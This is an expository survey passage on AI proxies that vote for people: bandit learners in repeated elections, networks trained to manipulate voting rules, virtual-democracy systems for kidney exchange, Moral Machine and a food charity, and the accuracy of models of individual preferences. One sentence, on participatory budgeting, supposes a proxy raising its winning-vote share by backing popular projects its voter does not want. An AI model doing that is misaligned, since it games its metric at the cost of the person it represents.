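- An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) program adds a bonus for ballots it has rarely tried. It picks the ballot with the highest q(a) + √(ln t / N(a)), where t is the number of rounds so far. After four rounds this gives 1.18 for A and B but 1.08 for C, so the program tries A or B again.

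If the rewards were fixed, an ε-greedy program's estimates would eventually approach the true averages, but this isn't guaranteed when everyone is learning. In rounds 3 and 4, the same ballot brought different rewards because another proxy had changed its vote.

Learning can still break some deadlocks. In one of the previous section's examples, two of three nurses rank A last, but A keeps winning because those two always switch at the same moment, one to B and the other to C. With ε-greedy proxies, C's supporter will at some point try B by chance while B's supporter stays with B. B then wins and both proxies get a reward. Both now have a higher estimate for B than for C, so they name B again in the next round. Voters without this memory are easily trapped. Goldberg, Mavronicolas and Wąs (2026), in *Complexity of (Non-)Convergence in Iterative Voting*, show that when two voters apply the same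 simple heuristic simultaneously, a cycle can occur under any rule that satisfies a slightly refined version of the unanimity condition.

However, ε-greedy voters never completely settle. With nine voters and ε at 0.1, at least one picks its ballot at random in 61% of rounds. SDM's instruction to stop at an unambiguous winner therefore needs a more exact definition of the winner, such as the roster that won most often in the last hundred rounds.

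### How often learners elect the Condorcet winner

Airiau, Grandi and Perotto (2017), in *Learning Agents for Iterative Voting*, put bandit learners into repeated plurality elections. Their main measure is Condorcet efficiency, which is how often the Condorcet winner is elected when one exists. Grandi (2022), in *Interaction and Expressivity in Collective Decision-Making*, reports that with nine voters and seven options, the learners elected the Condorcet winner in about 85% of cases after about 300 rounds, averaged over 7,331 preference profiles. This was better than standard forms of iterated voting and many classical one-round rules. Grandi (2024), in *Can AI and Democracy Be Reconciled?*, reports that the learners matched the Borda count after 50 to 100 rounds. Airiau and colleagues also report that the decisions keep their good properties as the number of voters or options grows.

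The profiles came from an urn model, which makes voters' preferences partly alike. The urn starts with one copy of every possible ranking. Each voter draws one, then returns it with extra copies, so later voters are more likely to draw the same ranking. At the study's setting of 10% correlation, the second voter has about a 10% chance of copying the first, and the ninth has about a 47% chance of copying an earlier voter. The voters therefore form small blocs with identical rankings, but different blocs' rankings are unrelated. Unlike the nurses' preferences, the model does not place the options on a line from rigid to flexible.

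The result is impressive given how little the programs learn from each round, but a designer who already has a reward model for every nurse has much more information. Software could read a complete ranking from each model and apply the Copeland rule. This takes one step and elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, while the learners succeed in 85% of those cases. The case for learning is stronger if the proxies run on the nurses' own devices and nobody wants to hand over complete rankings, because each proxy then reveals only its ballots. Even so, hundreds of ballots cast in response to known results could reveal a lot about a nurse's preferences.

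In the paper accompanying his 2022 talk, Grandi names artificial agents that vote on people's behalf as a further step for research. He describes the experiments with bandit learners as initial work on this.

### Voting on several questions at once

Liekah's thesis, which Grandi supervised, matches SDM's description of the simulation behind the 2020 proposal. It extends the method to votes on several yes-or-no questions, each decided by majority. Its example resembles the three-question vote in the previous section, but gives complete rankings of the outcomes. An outcome such as 110 means yes to the first two questions and no to the third. The points are those of the Borda count.

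| Points | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 110 | 101 | 011 |
| 6 | 101 | 011 | 110 |
| 5 | 011 | 110 | 101 |
| 4 | 001 | 010 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 010 |
| 2 | 010 | 001 | 001 |
| 1 | 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 0 | 111 | 111 | 111 |

If everyone votes for her first choice, the result is 111, which scores 0 with all three voters. If the first voter's program then tries 100, the second question fails and the result becomes 101, which scores 6, 7 and 5. The average score, 6, is the highest possible for these voters. No voter can do better by switching alone, so the result is also an equilibrium.

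If all three programs make the equivalent change in the same round, by casting 100, 001 and 010, every question fails and the result is 000, which scores 1 with everybody. With ε at 0.1, exactly one of the three programs picks at random in 24% of rounds, while all three do so in only 0.1%. Random exploration therefore usually lets one program test a change while the others keep voting as before.

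Liekah simulated groups of 3, 5 and 15 voters with up to six questions. Each game lasted 2,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 500 games. Liekah measured success by the average score in points, as in the example. The programs learned from one of two rewards. The linear reward equalled the points, while the exponential reward was 1/2 for a voter's first choice, 1/4 for her second, 1/8 for her third, and so on.

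| Questions | Voters | Linear reward | Exponential reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | UCB learned faster and ended higher | ε-greedy did well quickly, UCB slowly |
| 3 | 15 | Both improved slowly, UCB ended higher | ε-greedy gained little, UCB rose slowly without overtaking it |
| 4 | 5 | ε-greedy ended slightly higher | ε-greedy did well quickly, UCB slowly |
| 4 | 15 | Both improved | Little improvement |
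| 6 | 3 | ε-greedy improved greatly | Little improvement |

With linear rewards, ε-greedy programs also kept improving in the largest case, which had 15 voters and six questions. Purely greedy programs, which Liekah tested with three voters and four questions, stopped improving at a mediocre result.

The size of the exploration bonus helps to explain why UCB did badly with exponential rewards. If a program tries each of the eight ballots equally often over 2,000 rounds, the bonus for each is still √(ln 2000 / 250), or about 0.17. This is small when rewards are linear and neighbouring outcomes differ by 1, but with exponential rewards a voter's second and third choices differ by only 0.125, so the bonus can outweigh the difference. With six questions, there are 64 possible ballots, and the bonus after the same number of rounds would be about 0.49. That is almost the whole range of possible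 rewards, and the program would still be choosing almost at random when the game ended.

Multiplying every reward by ten would make no difference to an ε-greedy program, but it would make a UCB program settle sooner. As the earlier proofs showed, a person's choices don't determine the scale of her utilities. A designer who gives proxies the UCB rule would still have to choose a scale, and proxies with larger rewards might settle while the others were still adapting to them.

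The shape of the reward also changes the programs' objective. One ballot might always lead to a voter's third choice, while a riskier one leads to her first choice 30% of the time and her last choice otherwise. The linear reward averages 5 for the safe ballot and 2.1 for the risky one, so the program learns to cast the safe ballot. The exponential reward averages 0.125 and about 0.153, so the program learns to cast the risky one. The right shape depends on how much a person values each outcome.

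Larger groups are harder for two reasons. First, a voter's ballot can change the result on a question only if the others split evenly. When everybody votes at random, this happens half the time with three voters but only 21% of the time with 15, so a program can learn little about its own ballot from most rewards. Second, larger groups have less to gain. If the voters' rankings are unrelated, the best of the eight outcomes scores about 5.5 on average with three voters but only 4.4 with 15, compared with 3.5 for an outcome drawn at random. A small improvement in a large group therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the programs failed to learn.

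Liekah compared the programs with one another and with random voting. Since the measure is the average Borda score, a Borda count of the voters' full rankings would reach the best possible result in one round. The simulations are a proof of concept, showing that simple learners can escape a bad result using very little information. They give no reason to prefer learning when the full rankings are known.

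People have voted repeatedly on similar questions in the laboratory. *Voting behavior in one-shot and iterative multiple referenda*, by Grandi, Lang and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 147 participants voted on two yes-or-no issues and received payoffs that depended on the winning combination. Repetition significantly raised welfare in four of the five repeated elections. Grandi mentions a similar experiment by another team that found no significant improvement, and suggests that its voting situations left less room for one. The payoffs specified exactly what each result was worth to each participant, as rewards do for the programs.

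### Strategic moves without learning

Repeated voting can also improve results when voters follow a fixed rule and remember nothing. Grandi, Loreggia and colleagues (2013), in *Restricted Manipulation in Iterative Voting*, let one voter at a time change her ballot by one of these moves:

- *Second choice.* If the current winner is neither her first nor her second choice, she moves her second choice to the top.
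- *Best winning move.* She looks at the options that she ranks above the current winner and could make win, and moves her favourite among them to the top.
- *Pragmatist.* She moves to the top her favourite among the two or three options that lead the first count.

In the nurses' ward example, the vote uses plurality and ties go to A. Any of the three rosters can win under the second-choice move, depending on the order of moves. Under the best winning move, nobody can act, so A remains the winner. The two-option pragmatist move turns the vote into a runoff between A and C, which C wins.

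The simulation used 10,000 profiles that had a Condorcet winner, each with five options and rankings drawn completely at random. With 50 voters, repetition made most rules more likely to elect the Condorcet winner. The runoff, also called the single transferable vote, did best. It was good at electing Condorcet winners even without repetition, and the best winning move raised its efficiency above 95%. For plurality, the gain was larger in small groups and levelled off at around 60 voters.

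The Borda count did not improve, and neither did veto, which counts only last places. The result for veto follows from the moves, which all raise an option to the top of a ballot and so change the last place only when the raised option was there. Similarly, if a rule gives one point to each of a voter's top two options, swapping them does not change the scores.

In a later version of the study, Grandi and colleagues used the urn model to simulate elections with 10 voters and 25 options, like a group choosing a meeting time, and elections with 500 voters and five options. The gains were clearer with 10 voters. They shrank as voters' preferences became more alike, because voters had a reason to change their votes in fewer elections. Plurality elections in which votes changed took an average of three changes to settle, and never more than nine. The winners' Borda scores rose only slightly.

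A further test drew rankings from real data on Netflix film ratings and skating results. Only about 5 to 10 of 10,000 simulated elections with 500 voters had any strategic moves. Repetition therefore had almost no effect when preferences resembled those of real people, although close results are also rarer among 500 voters than on a ward of nine. A fair test of SDM's proposal would need real rankings from small groups.

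### Networks that learn to manipulate

Bandit learners start each election without knowing how people tend to vote. A proxy could instead practise on thousands of generated elections and then apply what it learned to a new one. In *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 70,000 small neural networks to do this for a single voter. Each network received the voter's utilities and partial information about the election, such as the number of first-place votes for each option or the winner of each head-to-head contest, and then chose a ranking to submit. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options, and all the other voters voted honestly.

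The researchers measured a network's profit as the average utility it gained over honest voting, divided by the difference between the voter's best and worst options. When voters' utilities were independent and random, large enough networks profited under all eight voting rules in the study, just from knowing who won each head-to-head contest. The size of the profit varied greatly:

- The Borda count was very easy to manipulate, and even relatively small networks learned how.
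- The runoff offered large gains to a voter with complete information, but the networks found few of them.
- Two rules that always elect a Condorcet winner were the hardest to manipulate overall. Minimax picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is narrowest. Split Cycle ignores the narrowest majority in every cycle and elects the options that no remaining majority defeats.

With six options, first-place counts were of little use except for manipulating plurality. The information shown to the proxies therefore affects what they can learn to exploit.

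In a second set of elections, voters and options were points on a plane, and a voter's utility for an option depended on the distance between them. Profits fell by about half, and the best networks could no longer profit against minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's method, which repeatedly eliminates options with below-average Borda scores. Nurses' preferences over rosters probably have more structure than random numbers, so these results may be more relevant.

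A voting rule that resists manipulation suits a hospital that wants honest reports, but it also weakens the case for repeated voting. Tactical proxies have little to learn under such a rule and will usually elect the same winner as a single honest vote. Holliday and colleagues did not determine what happens when every voter is strategic, or whether the group as a whole gains or loses.

### Learning to elect a committee

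*Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty* (Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki, 2026) simulates elections with several winners in which every voter learns. Each voter approves any number of candidates, and a rule picks a committee of K members. The elections had up to 40 voters and 20 candidates. The voters were programs that used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the bandit's separate estimate for each ballot. They voted only once in each election and learned over many elections.

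Under one of the rules, sequential proportional approval voting, candidates win seats one at a time. A ballot counts fully until one of its approved candidates wins, then as a half until a second wins, then as a third. If a nurse's favourite candidate is sure to win, she can benefit by not approving him, because her ballot then keeps its full weight for her second choice. When the programs had access to everyone's preferences and could gain by voting insincerely, they reliably found a way to do so, often by not approving their own favourites.

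When the programs were given only their own preferences, they stopped using such tricks. In every setting, they learned to approve their top few candidates, with a cutoff that depended on the rule and the committee size. These strategies were close to an equilibrium, since no voter could gain more than 0.05 by deviating, where each voter's utilities for all the candidates add up to 1. The elected committees also satisfied several formal standards of proportional representation, which protect groups large enough to deserve seats.

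However, voters usually approved too few candidates to maximise total welfare. Bürgermeister and colleagues therefore tested a minimum number of approvals equal to 40% of the committee size, rounded down, so voters electing a committee of ten had to approve at least four candidates. This raised welfare in about half of the 576 election experiments and lowered it in 3%. The designer of a proxy vote could set a similar minimum without knowing anybody's preferences. But the welfare figures depend on normalising each voter's utilities to the same total.

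*Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (Adams, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2025) applies multi-agent learning to votes on how to spend public money. Its system is meant to help citizens by finding voting strategies that increase the proportion of their vote that goes to winning projects. On its own, this would be a risky goal for a proxy, which could achieve it by voting only for projects that are already popular, whether or not its voter wants them.

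### From exact preferences to learned ones

Airiau, Liekah, Grandi, Holliday, Bürgermeister and their colleagues all give their programs rewards based on the voters' exact preferences. None of these simulations includes the errors a reward model would make after learning from a nurse's behaviour. Those errors matter because a repeated vote can only respond to the proxies' estimates of what people want.

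On the nurses' ward, five nurses prefer roster B to roster A and four prefer A to B. If each proxy independently has a 10% chance of getting this comparison wrong, there is a 71% chance that most proxies favor B. Even a procedure that always follows the proxies' majority would therefore pick the wrong roster of the two 29% of the time, compared with a 15% failure rate for the learners in Airiau and colleagues' simulation, which had perfect information about their own preferences.

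Independent errors cancel out in large groups. If 5,000 people prefer B and 4,000 prefer A, the same error rate would still leave about 4,900 proxies for B and 4,100 for A. But errors in the same direction add up. Suppose one in five of the nurses who prefer B has worked fixed shifts for so long that her proxy wrongly infers from this habit that she prefers A. The expected count is then 4,000 for B and 5,000 for A, and further rounds will not correct it.

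Rostering nurses can also involve far more options. A bandit learner keeps a separate estimate for every ballot, and with 64 ballots and 2,000 rounds it can try each one only about 31 times. If nine nurses each work an early, late or night shift or have the day off, there are 4⁹, or 262,144, possible rosters for a single day. Bandit learners would therefore need a shortlist, or a network that can generalise from one roster to another.

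## Studies that elicit preferences from people and let models of them vote

The simulated voters knew exactly what they wanted, but between 2016 and 2019 researchers also built three systems on the judgements of real people, for kidney transplants, self-driving cars and food donations. The car and food systems use virtual democracy, in which people compare example cases, software learns a model of each person from those comparisons, and the models vote on new cases on people's behalf. The three systems test whether software can learn usable models of people. None of them repeats the vote, so they don't test whether repeated voting between such models would settle on a good result.

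### Breaking ties between kidney patients

A person who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate one but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors, and software searches for the swaps that allow the most transplants. Often several sets of swaps tie for the most. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other pairs each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, so one patient with type B has to wait. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used people's moral judgements to break such ties.

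The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited through the online platform Mechanical Turk, to name four characteristics of patients that ought to affect who gets a kidney and four that ought not to. The characteristics people most often named as acceptable were age, health-related behaviour and general health. The researchers gave each of these three characteristics two possible values and combined them into eight fictional patients. Another 289 people then saw all 28 possible pairs of patients and chose who in each pair should get the only available kidney.

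The researchers pooled the 8,092 answers and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, in which each patient has a positive score p and the chance of choosing patient i over patient j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). They also fitted a simpler model, in which each characteristic multiplies a patient's score by a fixed amount.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score | Score from characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94% | 1 | 1 |
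| 30, rarely drinks, past cancer | 77% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, drinks heavily, past cancer | 44% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, rarely drinks, past cancer | 36% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, drinks heavily, past cancer | 6% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The last column of the published table doesn't fit the model's formula as printed. Several rearrangements of its figures would fit, and the one used here also keeps the patients in the same order as the other columns. If this arrangement is right, being 70 instead of 30 multiplies a patient's score by 0.089, heavy drinking multiplies it by 0.132, and past cancer multiplies it by 0.291. Since everyone judged every pair, the ranking is the same as under the Borda count.

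The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then uses the scores to choose among the solutions that reach this number, so it never gives up a transplant to favour a preferred patient. Freedman and colleagues imposed this limit because nobody had answered questions about whether, say, two patients of one kind should take priority over three of another.

In 20 simulated five-year runs, the algorithm matched about 62% of pairs whether or not it used the scores. Every kind of patient had about the same chance of a match without the scores, but when the algorithm used them, the top-ranked patients got a match nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked ones. Almost all of the difference was among hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

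The sizes of the scores made little difference. The researchers replaced them with almost equal weights in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and got nearly the same matches. The sizes can matter in principle, for example in a tie between helping the top- and bottom-ranked patients and helping the two ranked second and third. The first pair has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 to 0.340), but the second pair has the higher total under the nearly equal weights (1.997 to 1.993). Such ties must have been rare or unimportant in the simulated pools.

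This matters because the scores don't measure how much good a transplant does. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, saw this as the main limitation of the kidney study. Even if 90% of people would choose a young patient over an old one, helping the young patient isn't necessarily nine times as valuable. Freedman and colleagues make the same point about their own scores, and the test with nearly equal weights suggests that treating the scores as measures of benefit did little harm in their setting. It could do more harm in an exchange that used the scores to decide whether to help a few high-scoring patients or a larger number of low-scoring ones.

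### One model for 1.3 million people

On the Moral Machine website, visitors decide whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve. Each choice would kill a different group of people or animals, and each session has 13 such dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 of these decisions, from 1,303,778 people, to build a system that could choose in the visitors' place.

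Each outcome has 23 features, such as whether the victims are passengers, whether they are crossing legally, and how many are women, athletes or dogs. A person's utility for an outcome is a weighted sum of these features, with a separate list of weights β for each person. The model is almost the same as Bradley–Terry but uses the cumulative normal distribution Φ instead of a logistic curve, so the chance that a person chooses outcome x over outcome z is Φ(β · (x − z)).

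A car has no time to run a million models in an emergency. The researchers therefore averaged everyone's weights into one list, which the car would use to choose the outcome with the highest utility. They intended this only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the accident has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do.

They also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once people's models have been averaged. The summary model gives each outcome an average utility plus random noise of equal size. If x has a higher average than z, any ranking with x above z is at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped. A voting rule that treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up must therefore accept x whenever it accepts z. Plurality, the Borda count and the Copeland rule agree because they all meet this condition.

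The voting rules agree because the summary model averages away the differences between voters. On the nurses' ward, plurality elects roster A and the Borda count elects roster B, but the two rules can't pick different winners when the rankings are generated by a summary model. Averaging also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because their fitted weights are larger.

To test how well individual models can be learned, Noothigattu and colleagues created artificial voters whose true weights they knew. With 20 voters, ten features and five options, voting with the learned models gave the same winner as voting with the true ones in 84.3% of cases after 30 comparisons per voter, and in 92.4% after 100. With 20 features, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%. Moral Machine has 23 features and about 14 comparisons per person, so several very different lists of weights may fit all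 of one person's answers. The researchers acknowledge that this number of comparisons may be too small for accurate individual models. They cite later work in which Kim and colleagues predicted people's choices better by assuming that individual weights come from a common distribution.

On the real data, the system's reported accuracy was 98.2% with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how often the summary model agreed with a Borda count over the individual models. Nobody knows how often either would have agreed with a real vote by the 1.3 million visitors.

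*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using the data this way at all. It cites Edmond Awad, one of the website's creators, as saying that its purpose was to describe people's preferences, and contrasts this with the proposal to automate decisions. The website asked visitors which outcome they would prefer the car to choose, so their answers are relevant. But a visitor who spends a few minutes on an imaginary accident hasn't agreed to set a rule for real ones, and might have thought longer if she had known her answers would be used that way.

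### Stakeholders' models for a food charity

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, matches donated food with organisations that can distribute it, such as food pantries and housing authorities. From 2017, researchers worked with the charity on a system that recommends which organisation should receive each donation. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes the system.

The voters were 23 people with a stake in the decisions: three employees, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers who deliver the food. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* that each voter answered roughly 100 questions. Each question described a donation and two possible recipients using seven features, including the distance from the donor and the time since the recipient's last donation. Software learned a separate model for each voter from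 these answers.

When a donation comes in, each model ranks hundreds of possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. The system didn't need a summary model, because there were few voters and a decision about a donation is less urgent than one about a car whose brakes have failed. The stakeholders themselves decided how much weight each group should have, which affects how much each person counts. If the four groups had equal weight, each of the three employees would count twice as much as each of the six donors.

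The Borda count also made the recommendations easier to explain. A user can click on a recommended recipient to see its average position in the rankings predicted for donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. The system also shows how the recipient stands out, for example by having the eighth-shortest drive.

### Which voting rules tolerate wrong predictions

A model of a person will sometimes rank options differently from the person. Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules would usually give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones. They assumed that each voter has a true ranking, and that the chance of predicting a particular ranking is proportional to φᵈ, where d is the number of pairs the prediction puts in the wrong order and φ, between 0 and 1, sets how noisy the predictions are. With three options and φ = 1/9, the predicted ranking is right 80% of the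 time. It correctly orders two options that are neighbours in the true ranking 90% of the time, and the first and last options 98% of the time.

Their main theorem is that the Borda count tolerates such errors when the gaps between options' scores are large enough. Suppose the predictions for two options κ places apart are correct more than half the time. Then for any small ε there is a constant T such that, if option x beats option y by an average of at least 2T × κ log κ points per voter in the true rankings, the predicted rankings keep x ahead of y with probability at least 1 − εⁿ, where n is the number of voters.

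The proof starts from the fact that large errors are rare. The chance that a prediction moves an option up by s or more places is at most φˢ / (1 − φ), and the same limit applies to moving it down. For y to catch up, either x's average score must fall by s or y's must rise by s. Errors in many voters' rankings would have to add up to that amount, which becomes exponentially less likely as the number of voters grows.

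Rules that follow head-to-head majorities have no such guarantee, however large the electorate. Kahng and colleagues prove this for every rule that ranks the options in majority order whenever the majorities are consistent, including the Copeland rule. Their construction works with three options. Suppose 52% of voters rank a pantry first, a shelter second and a housing authority third, while 48% rank the shelter first, the housing authority second and the pantry third. With φ = 1/9, a large electorate gives these results:

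| | True rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer pantry to shelter | 52% | 48% |
| Prefer pantry to housing authority | 52% | 56% |
| Prefer shelter to housing authority | 100% | 90% |
| Average Borda points: pantry | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Average Borda points: shelter | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Average Borda points: housing authority | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The majority order puts the pantry first in the true rankings and the shelter first in the predicted ones. The pantry's supporters rank the shelter just below it, so 10% of their models reverse the two. The other voters rank the shelter two places above the pantry, so only 2% of their models reverse them. The pantry therefore loses more votes to errors than it gains, and adding voters makes the wrong result more certain. The Borda count gives the same order in both columns, because swapping two neighbours changes each of their scores by only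 one point.

However, even with perfect information, the Borda count puts the shelter first, although 52% of voters prefer the pantry. Kahng and colleagues compare each rule only with its own result on the true rankings. By that standard, a rule that always lists the options alphabetically would be perfect, because errors in the rankings never change its result. The Borda count's tolerance of errors is a reason to choose it only if the group already finds its results acceptable.

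In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, the Borda count made no mistakes when φ was 0.3 or less. At higher values it sometimes reversed options with similar scores, but these errors quickly became rarer as the gap in scores widened. The theorem is of little use for a small ward. With nine nurses and three rosters, roster B leads by only a third of a point per nurse on average. If φ is 1/9, the predicted rankings fail to make B the sole winner roughly a fifth to a quarter of the time.

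### How accurately the models predicted people

Of the three projects, only the food-rescue work reports how often the models of individuals predicted those individuals' own choices.

| Study | People | Comparisons per person | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman and colleagues | 289 | 28 | One ranking for everybody, which fits about 85% of answers |
| Noothigattu and colleagues | 1,303,778 | About 14 | Summary agrees with individual models in 95–98% of test cases |
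| Lee and colleagues | 23 | Roughly 100 | Individual models predict about 90% of comparisons |

The 85% is calculated from the fitted scores as the average chance, over the 28 pairs, that a participant chooses the higher-scored patient. The researchers fitted those scores to the same participants' answers, so predictions for new people might be slightly less accurate.

This figure helps in judging the 90%. In the kidney study, using the same ranking for everyone would predict most answers, because most people agree on many of the pairs. For example, nearly everybody chooses a healthy 30-year-old over a 70-year-old who drinks heavily and has had cancer. The questions in the two studies were about different things, so we can't subtract one figure from the other. But high accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model has captured what is particular to one person. To show that, the model would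 have to do better than a pooled model on the questions that divide people.

A model can also be accurate on typical pairs and still make large errors in a long ranking. Kahng and colleagues point out that if the food-rescue models were right 90% of the time about neighbouring recipients, they would almost never be wrong about recipients 30 places apart, which seems too good to be true. If the 90% instead applies to recipients 30 places apart, their formula gives a φ of about 0.90, and the models order neighbours correctly only 53% of the time. A single voter's model could then separate good recipients from bad ones but would be little better than chance at choosing between her top two. The system relies on combining many voters to make finer distinctions, and on large gaps between recipients.

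### When people change their own answers

People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question again. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a problem for computational methods of eliciting preferences, which assume that an answer still holds when the system uses it.

Instability sets a ceiling on what any model can achieve. Suppose a person faces the same choice twice and each time picks the pantry with probability q, independently of her earlier answer. Her two answers differ with probability 2q(1 − q). A model that always predicts her more likely answer is right with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. If q is 0.9, her answers differ 18% of the time and the best possible model is right 90% of the time. More generally, if people change a share c of their answers, no fixed model can predict more than

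(1 + √(1 − 2c)) / 2

of them on average. This gives 95% when people change a tenth of their answers and 82% when they change 30%.

We can also use the formula to work out from a model's accuracy how often people would change their answers. Models that predict 90% of comparisons, as in the food-rescue project, imply that the voters would have changed at most about 18% of their answers if the researchers had repeated the questions at the time. This limit doesn't cover changes over the following months. A volunteer who loses her car may begin to care much more about distance, but her model will keep voting as before until she answers new questions.

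It also matters whether a person's answers change at random. If a nurse hesitates between two rosters and sometimes picks one, sometimes the other, asking her again gives a better estimate of how closely balanced they are. If she always chooses stability after a tiring week and flexibility after a quiet one, the model of her preferences depends on when she is surveyed. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise in Moral Machine answers to cancel out in the average, but misunderstandings that many visitors share would remain.

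The same ceiling applies to a language model that stands in for a particular person, for example by reading an interview with her and predicting her answers. Suppose she repeats her own answers 80% of the time and the stand-in matches 72% of them. The stand-in is then 90% as consistent with her as she is with herself, a fairer measure of its quality than the raw 72%. A chatbot that imitates people in general may match many of her answers without any information about her, so here too it helps to compare the stand-in with one built from someone else's interview.

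Stand-ins that are fairly accurate on average can still produce the wrong winner if they are less accurate for one side. Five of the nine nurses prefer roster B to roster A. Suppose stand-ins are 95% accurate for the four who prefer A but only 75% accurate for the other five, perhaps because the language model misinterprets how those five express themselves. The overall accuracy is 84%, but the expected vote is 5.05 to 3.95 in favour of A. If the stand-ins were 84% accurate for everybody, the expected vote would favour B. A developer who wants stand-ins to vote therefore needs to report their accuracy for each side of the disagreements that the vote will decide, as well as for each demographic group.

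### How the questions shape the weights

A model can give weight only to features that appear in the questions. The kidney study let participants propose the features, to reduce the researchers' influence, but the form of the question still affected which ones they named. In the open survey, nine people said a patient's criminal record should count and four said it should not. Freedman and colleagues suggest that as many as 30 might have said yes if asked about it directly, since few people think of criminal records when the subject is health. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably helps explain why 80 of the 100 participants named it.

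The researchers then narrowed the list to the top three factors. This excluded having dependents, which 18 participants thought should count, compared with 44 who named general health. If people in the main survey assumed that a 30-year-old was more likely to have small children, part of their concern for children would show up as a preference for youth. An exchange that applied the resulting weights would then favour young patients without children over older patients with them, which some of the same people might reject.

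The levels chosen for each feature also affect its weight. Age seems to matter more than past cancer in this study, but the study compares a 40-year age gap with a skin cancer in remission. The order might well be reversed if the patients were 45 and 55, or if the cancer were still active. No participant judged a patient aged 50, so that patient's score depends on how the modeller fills the gap between 30 and 70. Freedman and colleagues accept that a real exchange would need more values for each characteristic. They also recommend expert advice on matters such as the prognosis after skin cancer, because a participant who overestimates the danger gives an answer that doesn't reflect her values.

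Half of the participants saw each pair of patients with their positions reversed, so that a habit of choosing the upper one would not favour either patient.

Some features in the Moral Machine data may be unacceptable grounds for a decision, whatever weight people give them. The dilemmas vary the victims' sex and profession, and Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether these should decide who lives. The features also leave out the probability and severity of injuries, which a real car would have to estimate. A developer can delete a feature such as sex from the finished model, but the remaining weights still come from answers people gave when they could see that feature.

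A ward questionnaire that described rosters only by the number of night shifts and free weekends would produce precise weights for those two features but miss shift swaps, which many people in the Swiss focus groups wanted.

### Acceptance, influence and welfare

The food-rescue project went furthest in asking what participants thought of the system. *WeBuildAI* reports that they felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. It also reports that taking part in the design improved procedural fairness and the distribution of donations, made participants more aware of how algorithms work, and helped identify inconsistencies in the charity's decisions. The participants' confidence does not show that the models were accurate, but the individual models did predict most of each person's comparisons. The participants were few and closely involved, so patients or chatbot users who had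 answered a short online survey might feel differently about being represented by a model.

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues, with the example of an algorithm that assigns students to schools, that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of such systems. The objection applies to virtual democracy in general. A nurse who thinks the ward needs a tenth nurse cannot say so by comparing rosters. Even perfect models of all nine nurses would only choose among rosters that somebody else had drafted. The food-rescue stakeholders had somewhat more influence, since they also set the weights of the four groups.

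None of the three systems shows whether its decisions served people's utilities. The participants in the kidney study were not the patients, so their answers express moral judgements about strangers. A policy that followed those judgements perfectly could still leave patients worse off than another policy would. Food-rescue volunteers and recipients are affected by the decisions, but their comparisons don't put a donor's convenience and a hungry family's need on a common scale. A fairer distribution of food may still be good for reasons other than utility.

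*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* estimates utilities from data of this kind by fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices. On kidneys and food donations, people's preferences mostly agreed in direction but differed in apparent strength. On Moral Machine dilemmas and chatbot responses, they differed in direction too. If most people want the same thing, many ways of combining their preferences will give similar results, so a method's success on kidneys and food donations is weak evidence that it can handle disagreement about direction.

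For the chatbot data from 2,387 annotators, the paper compared RLHF, random dictatorship and a policy that maximises total estimated utility. All three left some people worse off than if a coin toss had chosen each response. The researchers then required that nobody's estimated utility fall below a chosen floor, which is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of utilities that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. The floor removed the worst losses but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. A small number of people accounted for most of that drop.

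Such a floor protects people only as well as their models describe them. The paper calculates each person's welfare from the same fitted preferences that it uses to choose the policy. If a model is wrong about someone, the calculation can show her above the floor when she is far below it. To check this independently, researchers would have to ask her about the results afterwards, or let her choose between the system's decisions and an alternative.

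## Training experiments on language models whose users disagree

The food-rescue researchers knew which stakeholder had given each answer, but developers of language models often have only pooled comparisons, so they can't build a proxy for each person. They can still choose how training handles a divided vote. Ordinary RLHF turns the vote into one score per answer, while two methods from 2025 try to preserve the split. Older methods look for a policy that no other policy beats, or estimate how widely opinions of each answer vary.

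### Several reward models that split like the population

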